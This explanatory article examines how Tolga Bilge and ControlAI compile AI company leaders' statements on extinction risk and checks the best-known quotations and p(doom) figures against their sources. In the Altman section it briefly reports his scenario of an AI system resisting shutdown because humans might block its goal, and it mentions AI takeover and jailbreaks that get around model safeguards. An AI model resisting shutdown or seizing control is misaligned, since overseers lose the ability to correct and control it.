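# Tolga Bilge's tracking of AI company leaders' statements on extinction risk

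## Who Tolga Bilge is and how the leaders' warnings are collected and used

Tolga Bilge is a British AI policy researcher at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. He collects and publicises what the heads of AI companies have said about the danger that AI could end humanity. ControlAI keeps two public lists, one of dated quotations about AI risk and one that sets companies' statements beside their actions. Neither list names an author, so it is unclear how much Bilge contributed to them.

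Bilge calls himself a superforecaster on his Bluesky profile. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers put probabilities on world events and the most accurate earned the title. Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* profiles an AI risk expert who qualified in the project's third season. Bilge also forecasts for the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where his profile shows an accuracy rank of 130th. Such ranks are based on questions that resolve soon enough to be scored. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way, so the title is evidence of care with probabilities in general but only weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

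In October 2023, while studying for a master's degree in mathematics at the University of Bergen, Bilge led an open letter calling for an international AI treaty. His group released it on the eve of the first global AI Safety Summit, hosted by Britain. According to PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), the signatories wanted global limits on the computation used to train any one model, a shared safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and a commission to monitor compliance. The letter, which the organisers also posted as *Urging an International AI Treaty*, includes a procedure for lowering the limits over time, since better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Luke Muehlhauser, then a board member of Anthropic, which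 makes the Claude models. Bilge was also lead author of a draft treaty, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

He later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a strategy for surviving superintelligence that ControlAI promotes. Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, lists him as an author of ControlAI's newsletter with Andrea Miotti, the group's founder and chief executive. Miotti says in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that AI development "is accelerating beyond anyone's ability to control it".

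### The terms and the 2023 statement

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. "Catastrophe" is broader and can include disasters that leave many survivors. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster, but speakers differ on what the disaster is and how soon it would come. In September 2025, for example, the interviewer in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom), which Axios explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers extinction and perhaps much else. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, so these numbers are beliefs rather than measurements.

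On its home page, ControlAI uses its own definition of superintelligence, an AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". This definition assumes part of the conclusion, because it takes little further argument to show that nobody could control a system that already outmatches every nation. Sceptics can accept that AI may come to outperform experts at every mental task and still doubt that it would have that much power.

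Most of the campaign's material goes back to a one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic.

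The sentence includes no account of how AI would kill people, no probability, no date and no remedy. The organisers kept it short deliberately. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might get them talking. People who disagree about nearly everything else can sign a text that short, so a signature is little evidence of what the signer thinks should happen next.

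### How the statements are collected

ControlAI dates its page of quotations, "What leaders say about AI", to September 2024. Each entry gives the speaker's name and position, the quotation, the month and year, and a link to a source. The entries are grouped under headings such as industry leaders, researchers, and policy figures. Altman and Elon Musk have eight entries each, with Altman's running from February 2015 to October 2025. The oldest entry is from 2011, by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Readers can follow one person's statements over a decade and check the wording against the sources.

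ControlAI has assembled a collection of warnings, though, not a survey of the industry. The industry heading covers fifteen people and one company. It includes Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Bill Gates, who no longer runs Microsoft. It leaves out Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's current chief. Not all the entries concern extinction. One is about wages under full automation, and in another Greg Brockman of OpenAI worries about rapid change in general.

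The second list, ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, followed in January 2025. It has a section for each company, headed by the chief executive's name and a reported valuation, with pairs of lines labelled "What They Say" and "What They Do". The quotations page presents the leaders' words as testimony about AI, while *Artificial Guarantees* uses some of the same words as a standard for judging the companies. These purposes conflict somewhat, because a reader who concludes from the second list that company leaders say whatever suits them has less reason to believe the statements in the first.

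Bilge also posts on X and Bluesky, though on Bluesky he mostly reposts other people. Between November 2024 and September 2025, his Bluesky account had only four posts he wrote himself and more than 16 reposts. The reposts include the announcements of *Artificial Guarantees* on 16 January 2025 and of its sequel on 14 February. Another, from 10 January, was about an old estimate by Legg of a 5% to 50% chance that humanity would die out within a year of AI reaching human level. On 7 January he reposted a comparison of an OpenAI lobbyist's statement that the company was not aiming for superintelligence with Altman's later open talk of building it.

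None of the four posts he wrote himself quotes a company leader on extinction. In the one closest in method, from 1 February 2025, he asked whether Altman had lied to President Trump about the money behind Stargate, a large data-centre project. Bilge cited Musk's claim that the backers lacked the funds, a remark by Nadella about Microsoft's spending, and reporting that the backers might have only $52 billion. He linked to a longer article in his personal newsletter, where a month earlier he had published "Two Years of AI Politics", concluding that "despite early success, the situation has worsened".

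ControlAI uses the quotations in its day-to-day campaigning on Bluesky. Over two days in November 2025, it posted warnings from Musk and from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and in between announced that a 90th British politician had backed its statement.

### The argument built on them

ControlAI's campaign page opens with the 2023 statement, then names three highly cited scientists who signed it, followed by "even the CEOs of the leading AI companies". ControlAI then claims that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and concludes that countries must together stop anyone from building it. Its reasoning is that the people building AI admit it could kill everyone, that a worry they share with leading scientists is not a fringe one, and that governments are therefore justified in imposing binding rules or a ban. ControlAI makes the second step explicit in *What is AI Extinction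 Risk?*, where it writes that this "isn't a niche concern."

The quotations are good evidence that some of the people building AI admit the danger. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement that explicitly mentions "extinction". But they don't represent all the builders. According to *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the warnings come from the heads of specialised AI companies, while most chief executives of the largest technology firms dismiss or play down the risk. The essay gives Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia as examples of these larger firms, and several of them build advanced models or supply the chips for them.

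The concern is also not fringe, since prominent people hold it, but that doesn't make it correct. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, made this objection in September 2026, after several Anthropic employees had said publicly that AI might kill billions of people. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI, whatever their staff believe. ControlAI's word "even" suggests the reply that people seldom criticize their own product, so they deserve extra credence when they do. That reply works only if the warnings run against the companies' interests, which critics dispute.

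The quotations give much weaker support for a ban. The 2023 signatories asked for a "global priority", which a government could satisfy with research money or safety testing. Some entries on the quotations page go further. Suleyman said in April 2024 that "we shouldn't be inventing it" until someone can prove it safe, and Musk favoured regulatory oversight as early as 2014. But most of the leaders quoted kept building AI, so as a group they evidently think the danger is compatible with continuing. To justify a ban, ControlAI also has to show that methods of control will not be ready in time, that states could enforce a ban on one another, and that the benefits lost would be worth giving up. The computing limits and compliance commission in Bilge's treaty letter were meant to address enforcement, and their merits don't depend on what Altman or Amodei have said.

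### The campaign in parliament

ControlAI launched an open call for binding rules on 24 January 2025, citing warnings from scientists and company heads. On 6 February it announced that politicians from across the British parties had backed the campaign, and described them as the first coalition of parliamentarians to acknowledge the extinction threat. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-writer, gives the fullest account of what followed. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest.

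The statement that politicians sign opens by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and "CEOs of leading AI companies" who have called extinction risk a global priority. The signatories add that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI, but they do not ask for a ban. In September 2025 ControlAI started a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, and the call for prohibition now appears on its home page directly above the number of supporting lawmakers. A visitor could easily mistake the signatures for endorsements of a ban.

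ControlAI counted more than 85 signatories on 3 November 2025 and 90 on 11 November. Friedman (2025), citing the group's blog in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, reported that the total passed 100 in the week of 11 December. By 5 May 2026 it had reached 125, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In August 2026 ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still listed "over 125", along with more than 30 supporters in Canada.

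ControlAI also counts the lawmakers it has briefed in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. The count was more than 300 in an earlier version of its home page and more than 400 by August 2026. Its US total of over 100 includes both members of Congress and their staff. Most of them seem to be staff, since lgonza and the co-writer count 18 members, plus staff from more than 90 offices.

ControlAI takes credit in its *2025 Impact report* for two House of Lords debates and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In March 2026, a cross-party group of eleven MPs tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by May.

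This is fast for a team of about three people working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign and probably the closest comparison, gathered 246 parliamentarians over five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership, was faster than ControlAI in the Commons. It won 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had about 46 after sixteen months. But the People's Pledge started with wide public support, whereas few politicians had heard of ControlAI's issue when it began. ControlAI also has much less access to ministers than the companies whose leaders it quotes. lgonza and the co-writer found that the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

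### Whether the quotations won the support

Every signatory endorsed a text that cites company chief executives, so they all had the leaders' words in front of them, but this doesn't show that the words persuaded anyone. ControlAI says on its home page that lawmakers support the campaign "in part" because they have received thousands of messages from constituents. The Torchbearer assessment estimates that the more than 10,000 emails sent by British subscribers brought in only five to ten signatories. Meetings brought in most of the signatories. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting.

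The conversion rate shows that the meetings go well, but not which part of them persuades politicians. A briefing contains much besides quotations, and nobody has compared briefings with and without quotations. Politicians who agree to a meeting may also be more open to the message than those who ignore the email.

Campaigners seem to expect the quotations to help. One lobbying *Cheat sheet* for volunteers, which points readers to Torchbearer's training material, includes among its "key stats to drop" a 10 to 25% chance of civilisational catastrophe, "per Anthropic CEO". In November 2024 Lord Knight of Weymouth told the House of Lords that AI could pose an extinction risk, "as recognised by world leaders, AI scientists, and leading AI company CEOs themselves". Bilge reposted the remark on 26 November. But Lord Knight could have learned of the leaders' warnings without the campaign's help.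 The Torchbearer authors say ControlAI began its outreach in December 2024, with no parliamentary contacts before then, and the 2023 statement had been in newspapers around the world.

A later episode suggests that a new warning can move politicians faster than a collection of old ones. In September 2026 a post by Jacob Coxon about the danger of AI went viral, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed it and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Within roughly 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Fortune (2026) judged the political response quicker and more bipartisan than after any of four earlier episodes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that some of the most influential people in AI had been giving similar estimates for years. Many of those estimates were already on ControlAI's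 page. The warning probably drew attention more because of who was speaking and how many people saw it than because of the number.

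## What the leaders have said, checked against the sources

Most entries on ControlAI's quotations page are a sentence or two from a much longer interview, talk or blog post. A quotation can be accurate word for word and still mislead, for instance if the speaker was joking or went on to name a different worry. Enough context survives to check at least the best-known quotations from Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis.

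### Sam Altman

Altman's earliest warning is among his plainest. In a February 2015 blog post, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes another line from the same post, that if humans are no longer the fittest species "we may go away", and nothing in either line suggests he was joking.

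In the next entry, from July 2015, Altman said AI would "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged this "at least partially in jest", and the second half does read as a punchline. Taken literally, the remark would put the chance of the end of the world above one half, far beyond anything else he has said. ControlAI prints the whole sentence, so readers can see the joke, but lists it among serious warnings without comment.

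The "lights out" remark comes from a venture capital event in San Francisco on 12 January 2023. Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both* that Altman paired it with a best case "so unbelievably good" that describing it makes you sound crazy. Shin reports that he added, "I'm more worried about an accidental misuse case in the short term." ControlAI's entry omits both the best case and the follow-up, so a reader can't tell that Altman was describing the two ends of a range, or that another risk worried him more in the short term. But the follow-up doesn't withdraw the warning, since he put misuse first only for the short term.

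Altman signed the extinction statement later in 2023. ControlAI then has no entry for him until June 2025, when he said OpenAI was above all "a superintelligence research company". In *Sam Altman's latest warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction*, published in ControlAI's newsletter, Bilge and Miotti (2025) wrote that Altman had "consistently sought to underplay the risk" since mid-2023. But someone who reads only the quotations page would think he had voiced the same concern for ten years.

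The first episode of Mathias Döpfner's podcast *MD MEETS* (2025), published on 1 October, prompted their article. Döpfner, who runs the publisher Axel Springer, asked whether Altman still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, and Altman answered "Yes." Döpfner borrowed the strong wording from the 2015 post, but Altman's answer was clear. Bilge and Miotti add that he described three ways things could go "super wrong". People could misuse obedient systems to make weapons, a system could resist being shut down because humans might block its goal, or billions of people could come to follow AI advice until the models were in effect making everyone's decisions. On 17 October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover.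 The two views are compatible, because the worst threat need not be the most likely, but a list that includes only the "Yes" omits what he said about accidental persuasion that month.

ControlAI has also claimed that Altman gave a 2% chance of extinction. The Döpfner interview is the natural place to look, but the written accounts of it don't support the claim. Döpfner's summary of the episode, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, mentions AI-driven warfare and "bad actors" but no number. Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* cites the episode for Altman but lists only ">0%", which would be odd if he had named a figure. Bilge and Miotti don't report one, though they had good reason to, and the quotations page doesn't include one either. The 2% figure needs to be checked against the recording before it is used.

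Altman's 2026 remarks are vaguer. In April, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". In September, at a G20 innovation summit, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He didn't mention extinction in either remark, so his "Yes" in October 2025 is still his clearest recent statement on it.

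### Dario Amodei

Amodei's statements have changed less. In July 2017, before he co-founded Anthropic, he brought up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear that AI could destroy humanity and said he could see no reason in principle why it couldn't happen, but he did not estimate how likely it was. In July 2023 he worried that within two or three years a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, could be "life or death".

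He first gave a number in October 2023 on the Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast, where he put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. In September 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is the top of his earlier range, but he may not have grown more pessimistic, because "really, really badly" could also cover disasters that fall short of civilisational scale.

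In January 2026 he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, and in a long essay that month he wrote that "humanity needs to wake up". He didn't give a new probability with either statement, and Axios was still citing the 25% in September 2026.

Other people have made that figure more definite than he did. Fortune (2026) reported a 25% chance that "the future (i.e., our existence)" will go really, really badly, but the bracketed words are the magazine's. CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*, based on an interview with ControlAI's Max Winga, went further and put the odds that people will be killed by the chatbot they use at work at "one in four", in the words of the article's writer rather than Winga. That figure probably comes from Amodei. If so, the article turned a vague statement about how things might go into a personal risk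 of death from a present-day product. ControlAI's own entries keep Amodei's wording.

### Elon Musk

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded the AI company xAI, has used the most vivid language of the four. In 2014 he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said "we are summoning the demon". In March 2018 he called AI "far more dangerous than nukes". By 2023 he had signed an open letter seeking a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, and Fortune (2023) quoted him on the chance that AI would "go Terminator".

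ControlAI appears to misquote Musk in an entry under November 2023, which has him calling AI "the most destructive force in history". *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, an online compilation of opinions about AI, has "disruptive" instead. It credits the line to his interview with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and includes his prediction of a time when "no job is needed". Musk almost certainly said "disruptive", which fits a remark about jobs far better, so ControlAI's version makes a forecast about employment read as a warning about destruction.

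Musk's figures on ControlAI's page date from 2025. In February he put a good outcome at about 80% and said there was "only 20% chance of annihilation". The word "only" shows that he meant this as the hopeful view, and ControlAI deserves credit for leaving it in. In March Senator Ted Cruz asked him how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%" and, when Cruz asked for a timeframe, "5 to 10 years". This is the most specific forecast any of the four has given, with an outcome, a probability and a period. But he held it loosely, halving the probability within one sentence, and the robots came from Cruz's question.

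Musk has since said more about control than about odds. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and in February he said it would be "foolish to assume" that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent. Axios still put his estimate at around 20% in September. Anyone who believes both the February remark and the 20% estimate must think that an AI outside human control would probably leave people alive.

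### Demis Hassabis

ControlAI has three entries for Hassabis, none with a probability. One is the 2023 extinction statement. In October 2023 he said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and respond without the same delay. That month he also suggested starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. In February 2025 he said that claiming there is nothing to worry about "seems insane" when the technology is so powerful and so poorly understood.

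Wikipedia lists Hassabis at ">0%", based on a February 2024 podcast. That rules out only zero, so he could privately believe 1% or 40%. The same caution seems to be common at his company. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind who also signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and "anything beyond that is just me guessing". The lack of a number doesn't mean that Hassabis thinks the risk is low, or that he is less worried than Musk, who is more willing to guess.

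### Shane Legg's answer of 2011

The clearest example of a quotation that changed as people repeated it comes from Legg, Hassabis's co-founder. In 2011 an interviewer for the forum LessWrong asked him how likely AI was to have consequences on the level of human extinction. Legg replied that humans will probably die out eventually, with technology likely playing a part, but that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year case, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

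The message that Bilge reposted in January 2025 shortened this to a claim that Legg "thought there was a 5 to 50% chance" of extinction within a year of human-level AI. It gives both numbers correctly and keeps the one-year window and the condition that human-level AI comes first. It also dates the forecast to 2011.

The phrase "a 5 to 50% chance" leaves out Legg's "I don't know" and both uses of "maybe". He offered two numbers, ten times apart, to illustrate how little he knew. The shortened version makes them sound like bounds from an analysis that ruled out 2% and 70%, though he had done no such analysis.

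The message's opening makes this worse by citing Legg's view that there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within three years. Readers will naturally multiply that by the 5 to 50% extinction figures and get a 2.5 to 25% chance of extinction by about 2029, a forecast Legg never gave. He had just reaffirmed the date, in 2025, but not the extinction figures, which were by then fourteen years old.

ControlAI's quotations page includes the full answer, with the words "I don't know". Wikipedia's table shortens it even more than the message did, to "c. 5–50%", and leaves out the time frame and the condition.

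### Why the figures cannot be ranked or averaged

Once the numbers stand in one column they look like measurements of the same thing. With the missing details put back, they don't.

| Speaker and date | Figure | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | none given |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
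| Musk, February 2025 | 20% | "annihilation" | none given |
| Musk, March 2025 | 20%, "maybe 10%" | killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years |
| Legg, June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | a year from roughly human-level AI |

The statements differ most in the outcomes they describe. Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, but he has not said in what share of those cases everyone dies. If extinction counts as one way for things to go really badly, his statement implies only that his extinction figure is no higher than 25%. To illustrate, the figure would be 5% if everyone died in a fifth of those cases and 20% if everyone died in four fifths. A ranking by headline number puts Amodei above Musk, but at 5% his extinction figure would be a quarter of Musk's.

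Real estimates show gaps of this size. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, cites a study in which the same experts gave 3% for existential risk from AI and 12% for an AI catastrophe. Wikipedia's table lists Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, at 50%, but on a podcast in April 2023 he gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He can hold both views if "doom" includes futures that most people survive.

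Ignoring time spans can mislead just as badly. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%. Musk gave Cruz a similar figure, but for a period of at most ten years. If a 20% risk per decade continued for thirty years, the total would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This is again an illustration, since neither man assumed a steady rate.

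Estimates can also depend on different conditions. A person may be estimating the overall risk, the risk if human-level AI arrives, or the risk if governments do nothing. Wikipedia lists Yoshua Bengio at 50%, based on a two-part estimate: an even chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or people would turn it against humanity at scale. If the second part depends on the first, multiplying them gives a risk of more than 25%.

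An average of such numbers is therefore not an estimate of anything. Surveys avoid part of the problem by asking everyone the same question. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave the chance of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Their median answer was 5%, and their mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high answers. These answers are still opinions. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also raises concerns about assigning a p(doom), though the people behind it are as alarmed as anyone in this debate.

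### What the list leaves out

The most telling omission from ControlAI's page is Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 remark to Technology Review that "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction" from practical issues such as privacy and bias. The page has three entries for him, all warnings, the earliest from April 2024. Less than a year after the remark, he was saying that nobody should invent such systems until someone can prove them safe. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been talking about different risks, but a reader of the page wouldn't know there was anything to explain.

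Altman's reassurances are missing too. Windows Central reported his prediction that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would arrive with "surprisingly little" societal impact. In July 2025 he agreed with most of the podcaster Theo Von's doubts about AI but, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported, offered a hopeful vision. Four days after the "sobering" interview of September 2026, he told the same reporter that this was the best time in the world to start a company. The Next Web noted the contrast in *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. Someone collecting only warnings, or only optimistic statements, could quote him accurately from one of these two interviews and leave out the other.

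ControlAI quotes Hinton and Bengio at length but has no entry for Yann LeCun, though all three are often called the godfathers of AI. LeCun considers extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", has no entry either.

The omissions hardly affect the claim that the heads of leading AI companies have publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction, because Suleyman's dismissal doesn't cancel his later warning. But a list of warnings cannot show what these people believe on balance or how worried the industry is.

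ControlAI's format also has an advantage over most of what circulates about p(doom), because its dates and links let a sceptic check the source and catch an error like "destructive". Some entries keep words that weaken the warning, such as Musk's 80% chance of a good outcome, or the statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he is "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" although the underlying risk is "pretty high". The compilation that includes LeCun and Andreessen is broader, but its editors interpret the quotations more freely. They attach a probability label to each one, often by their own estimate, and list Altman as thinking extinction "very unlikely" based on the 2023 statement, which contains no probability.

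## What the companies did, set beside what their leaders said

ControlAI announced *Artificial Guarantees* with the line "Know them by their deeds, not their words", in a post that Bilge shared. Each entry pairs a statement with an action, or sometimes a later statement, that seems to contradict it. For example, one entry under Amodei's name pairs the view that extinction risk should be a global priority with lobbying "for AI companies to only be fined after a catastrophic event occurs". The entries have no commentary, so readers have to judge how serious each mismatch is.

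ControlAI describes the contents as "inconsistent statements, shifting baseline tactics, and promises broken". These are different faults, and a company breaks its word only when it commits itself to something and then doesn't do it. A leader who says one thing in 2023 and another in 2025 has changed position, perhaps because he learned something and perhaps because the new position benefits him. When a company warns of a danger but lobbies against a law meant to reduce it, its lobbying is in tension with its beliefs, though it may sincerely think the law is badly designed.

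Few of the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI describe a broken promise. ControlAI contrasts Altman's "lights out" remark with his later view that human-level AI will "change the world much less than we think", and says OpenAI is "now promising" this, though it is a forecast rather than a promise. Another OpenAI entry comes closer. OpenAI had said that being a non-profit let it "stay accountable to humanity as a whole", and Altman then told shareholders it might become a for-profit corporation. He was only considering the change, but OpenAI had offered its non-profit structure as a reason to trust it.

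### Anthropic and the California bill

Three of ControlAI's four entries for Anthropic come from the dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the bill's main provisions would have required a developer training a frontier model to notify the state, share its safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe.

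In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to give up most of its power to penalise developers before any harm occurred, and to hold them liable for catastrophes instead. It also asked legislators to drop a planned new regulator. Legislators made several of these changes. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September.

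ControlAI's entry about fines is therefore a fair, though compressed, account of what Anthropic asked for in July. The other two entries are less precise. In one, ControlAI says Anthropic lobbied "against testing and auditing proposed by California regulators", although the bill came from a state senator. None of the three mentions the August letter, so a reader would assume that Anthropic opposed the bill throughout. OpenAI did oppose it, while Musk publicly backed it.

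In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a later bill by the same senator, and Newsom signed it. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It is much less demanding than SB 1047, so a company could consistently dislike SB 1047 and support SB 53. The endorsement still shows that Anthropic was willing to accept some binding state rules.

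Amodei has since moved towards the position that ControlAI accused him of resisting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. It also rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety, though two years earlier Anthropic had wanted California to rely mainly on liability. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei was pleased that other companies had come round to "the same positions we've been advocating for". That description is generous to Anthropic, which in 2024 asked California to weaken the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs.

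### Altman before the Senate

Altman's two Senate appearances offer a clearer contrast. In May 2023 he proposed an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". A licence is a form of government approval, so the two positions are hard to reconcile. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the two appearances, as did the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades the companies.

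Accounts differ on what Altman called disastrous. Mowshowitz quotes one summary in which Altman rejects a requirement that developers vet their own systems, which would amount to opposing any compulsory safety testing. Wildeford and the institute both say he was objecting to a requirement for government approval. Their version fits better with the rest of the hearing, where Altman said people want products that are "generally safe" and compared AI to aeroplanes, which passengers trust without testing them.

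Altman explained his change of mind when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether he would be happy with no rules at all. He replied that "some policy is good", but that he had grown more afraid of rules going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". Mowshowitz guesses instead that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington, which had shifted from restraining AI to beating China.

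Altman changed his position on licences, which he had never promised to keep supporting. The change would be easy to justify if he had decided that the risk was small, but his stated view of the danger changed much less than his view of the remedy. Five months after the hearing, he agreed on Döpfner's podcast that superintelligence was still the greatest threat to mankind's existence. He therefore needs to show that requiring approval before release would do more harm than good even with a risk that large, and a general fear of overregulation is only the start of that argument.

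### What Anthropic promised about the state of the art

ControlAI's remaining entry on Anthropic describes a broken promise that the company does not appear to have made. According to the entry, Anthropic said it "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities", then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 with the claim that the model "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The entry quotes Anthropic's claim about the model but gives the promise without quotation marks, in what seem to be ControlAI's own words.

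Anthropic's closest published statement is weaker. In a March 2023 essay on its approach to safety, the company said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. This publication policy does not commit Anthropic to keeping its future models behind anyone else's. Some people have recalled a stronger assurance from private conversations with Amodei. If he gave one, they have a legitimate complaint, but such recollections are poor evidence for a list of public promises.

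Anthropic's early conduct did match its leaders' cautious tone. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. It has since given up that restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell shares to the public.

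Amodei's defence is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company makes safe practices attractive to recruits and customers until its rivals copy them. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy therefore draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, which is a bad exchange if Anthropic's own safety standards are too low. The entry would be fair as a record of a changed position, but not of a broken promise, because it includes no promise.

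### Bilge's own articles

Bilge used the same method in an early 2025 article, "Stargate-gate: Did Sam Altman Lie to President Trump?". That January, Altman had stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture, with $100 billion to be spent almost immediately. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk then accused OpenAI and its partner SoftBank of not having the money. According to Telecomlive's *Elon Musk’s ‘they don’t have money’ for Sam Altman’s OpenAI*, Musk claimed that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", and Altman replied by inviting him to visit the first site, where work had begun.

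The $52 billion that Bilge cited from press reports would be about half of the first instalment and a tenth of the total. Altman's reply doesn't account for the rest, since a building site shows only that the project had started. But Altman lied only if he knew the money would not come, and large ventures often announce sums they still have to raise. Bilge put the charge as a question, and the evidence supports little more than that. The article has little bearing on extinction risk, though readers who distrust Altman about money may trust him less about danger.

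A message Bilge reposted about OpenAI's chief lobbyist is harder to classify. She denied in 2024 that the company was aiming for superintelligence, but Altman soon talked openly of building it. The company may have changed its position after her denial, or Altman may already have had the aim in 2024, in which case her denial was false, whether or not she knew it. The post doesn't include evidence to show which is true.

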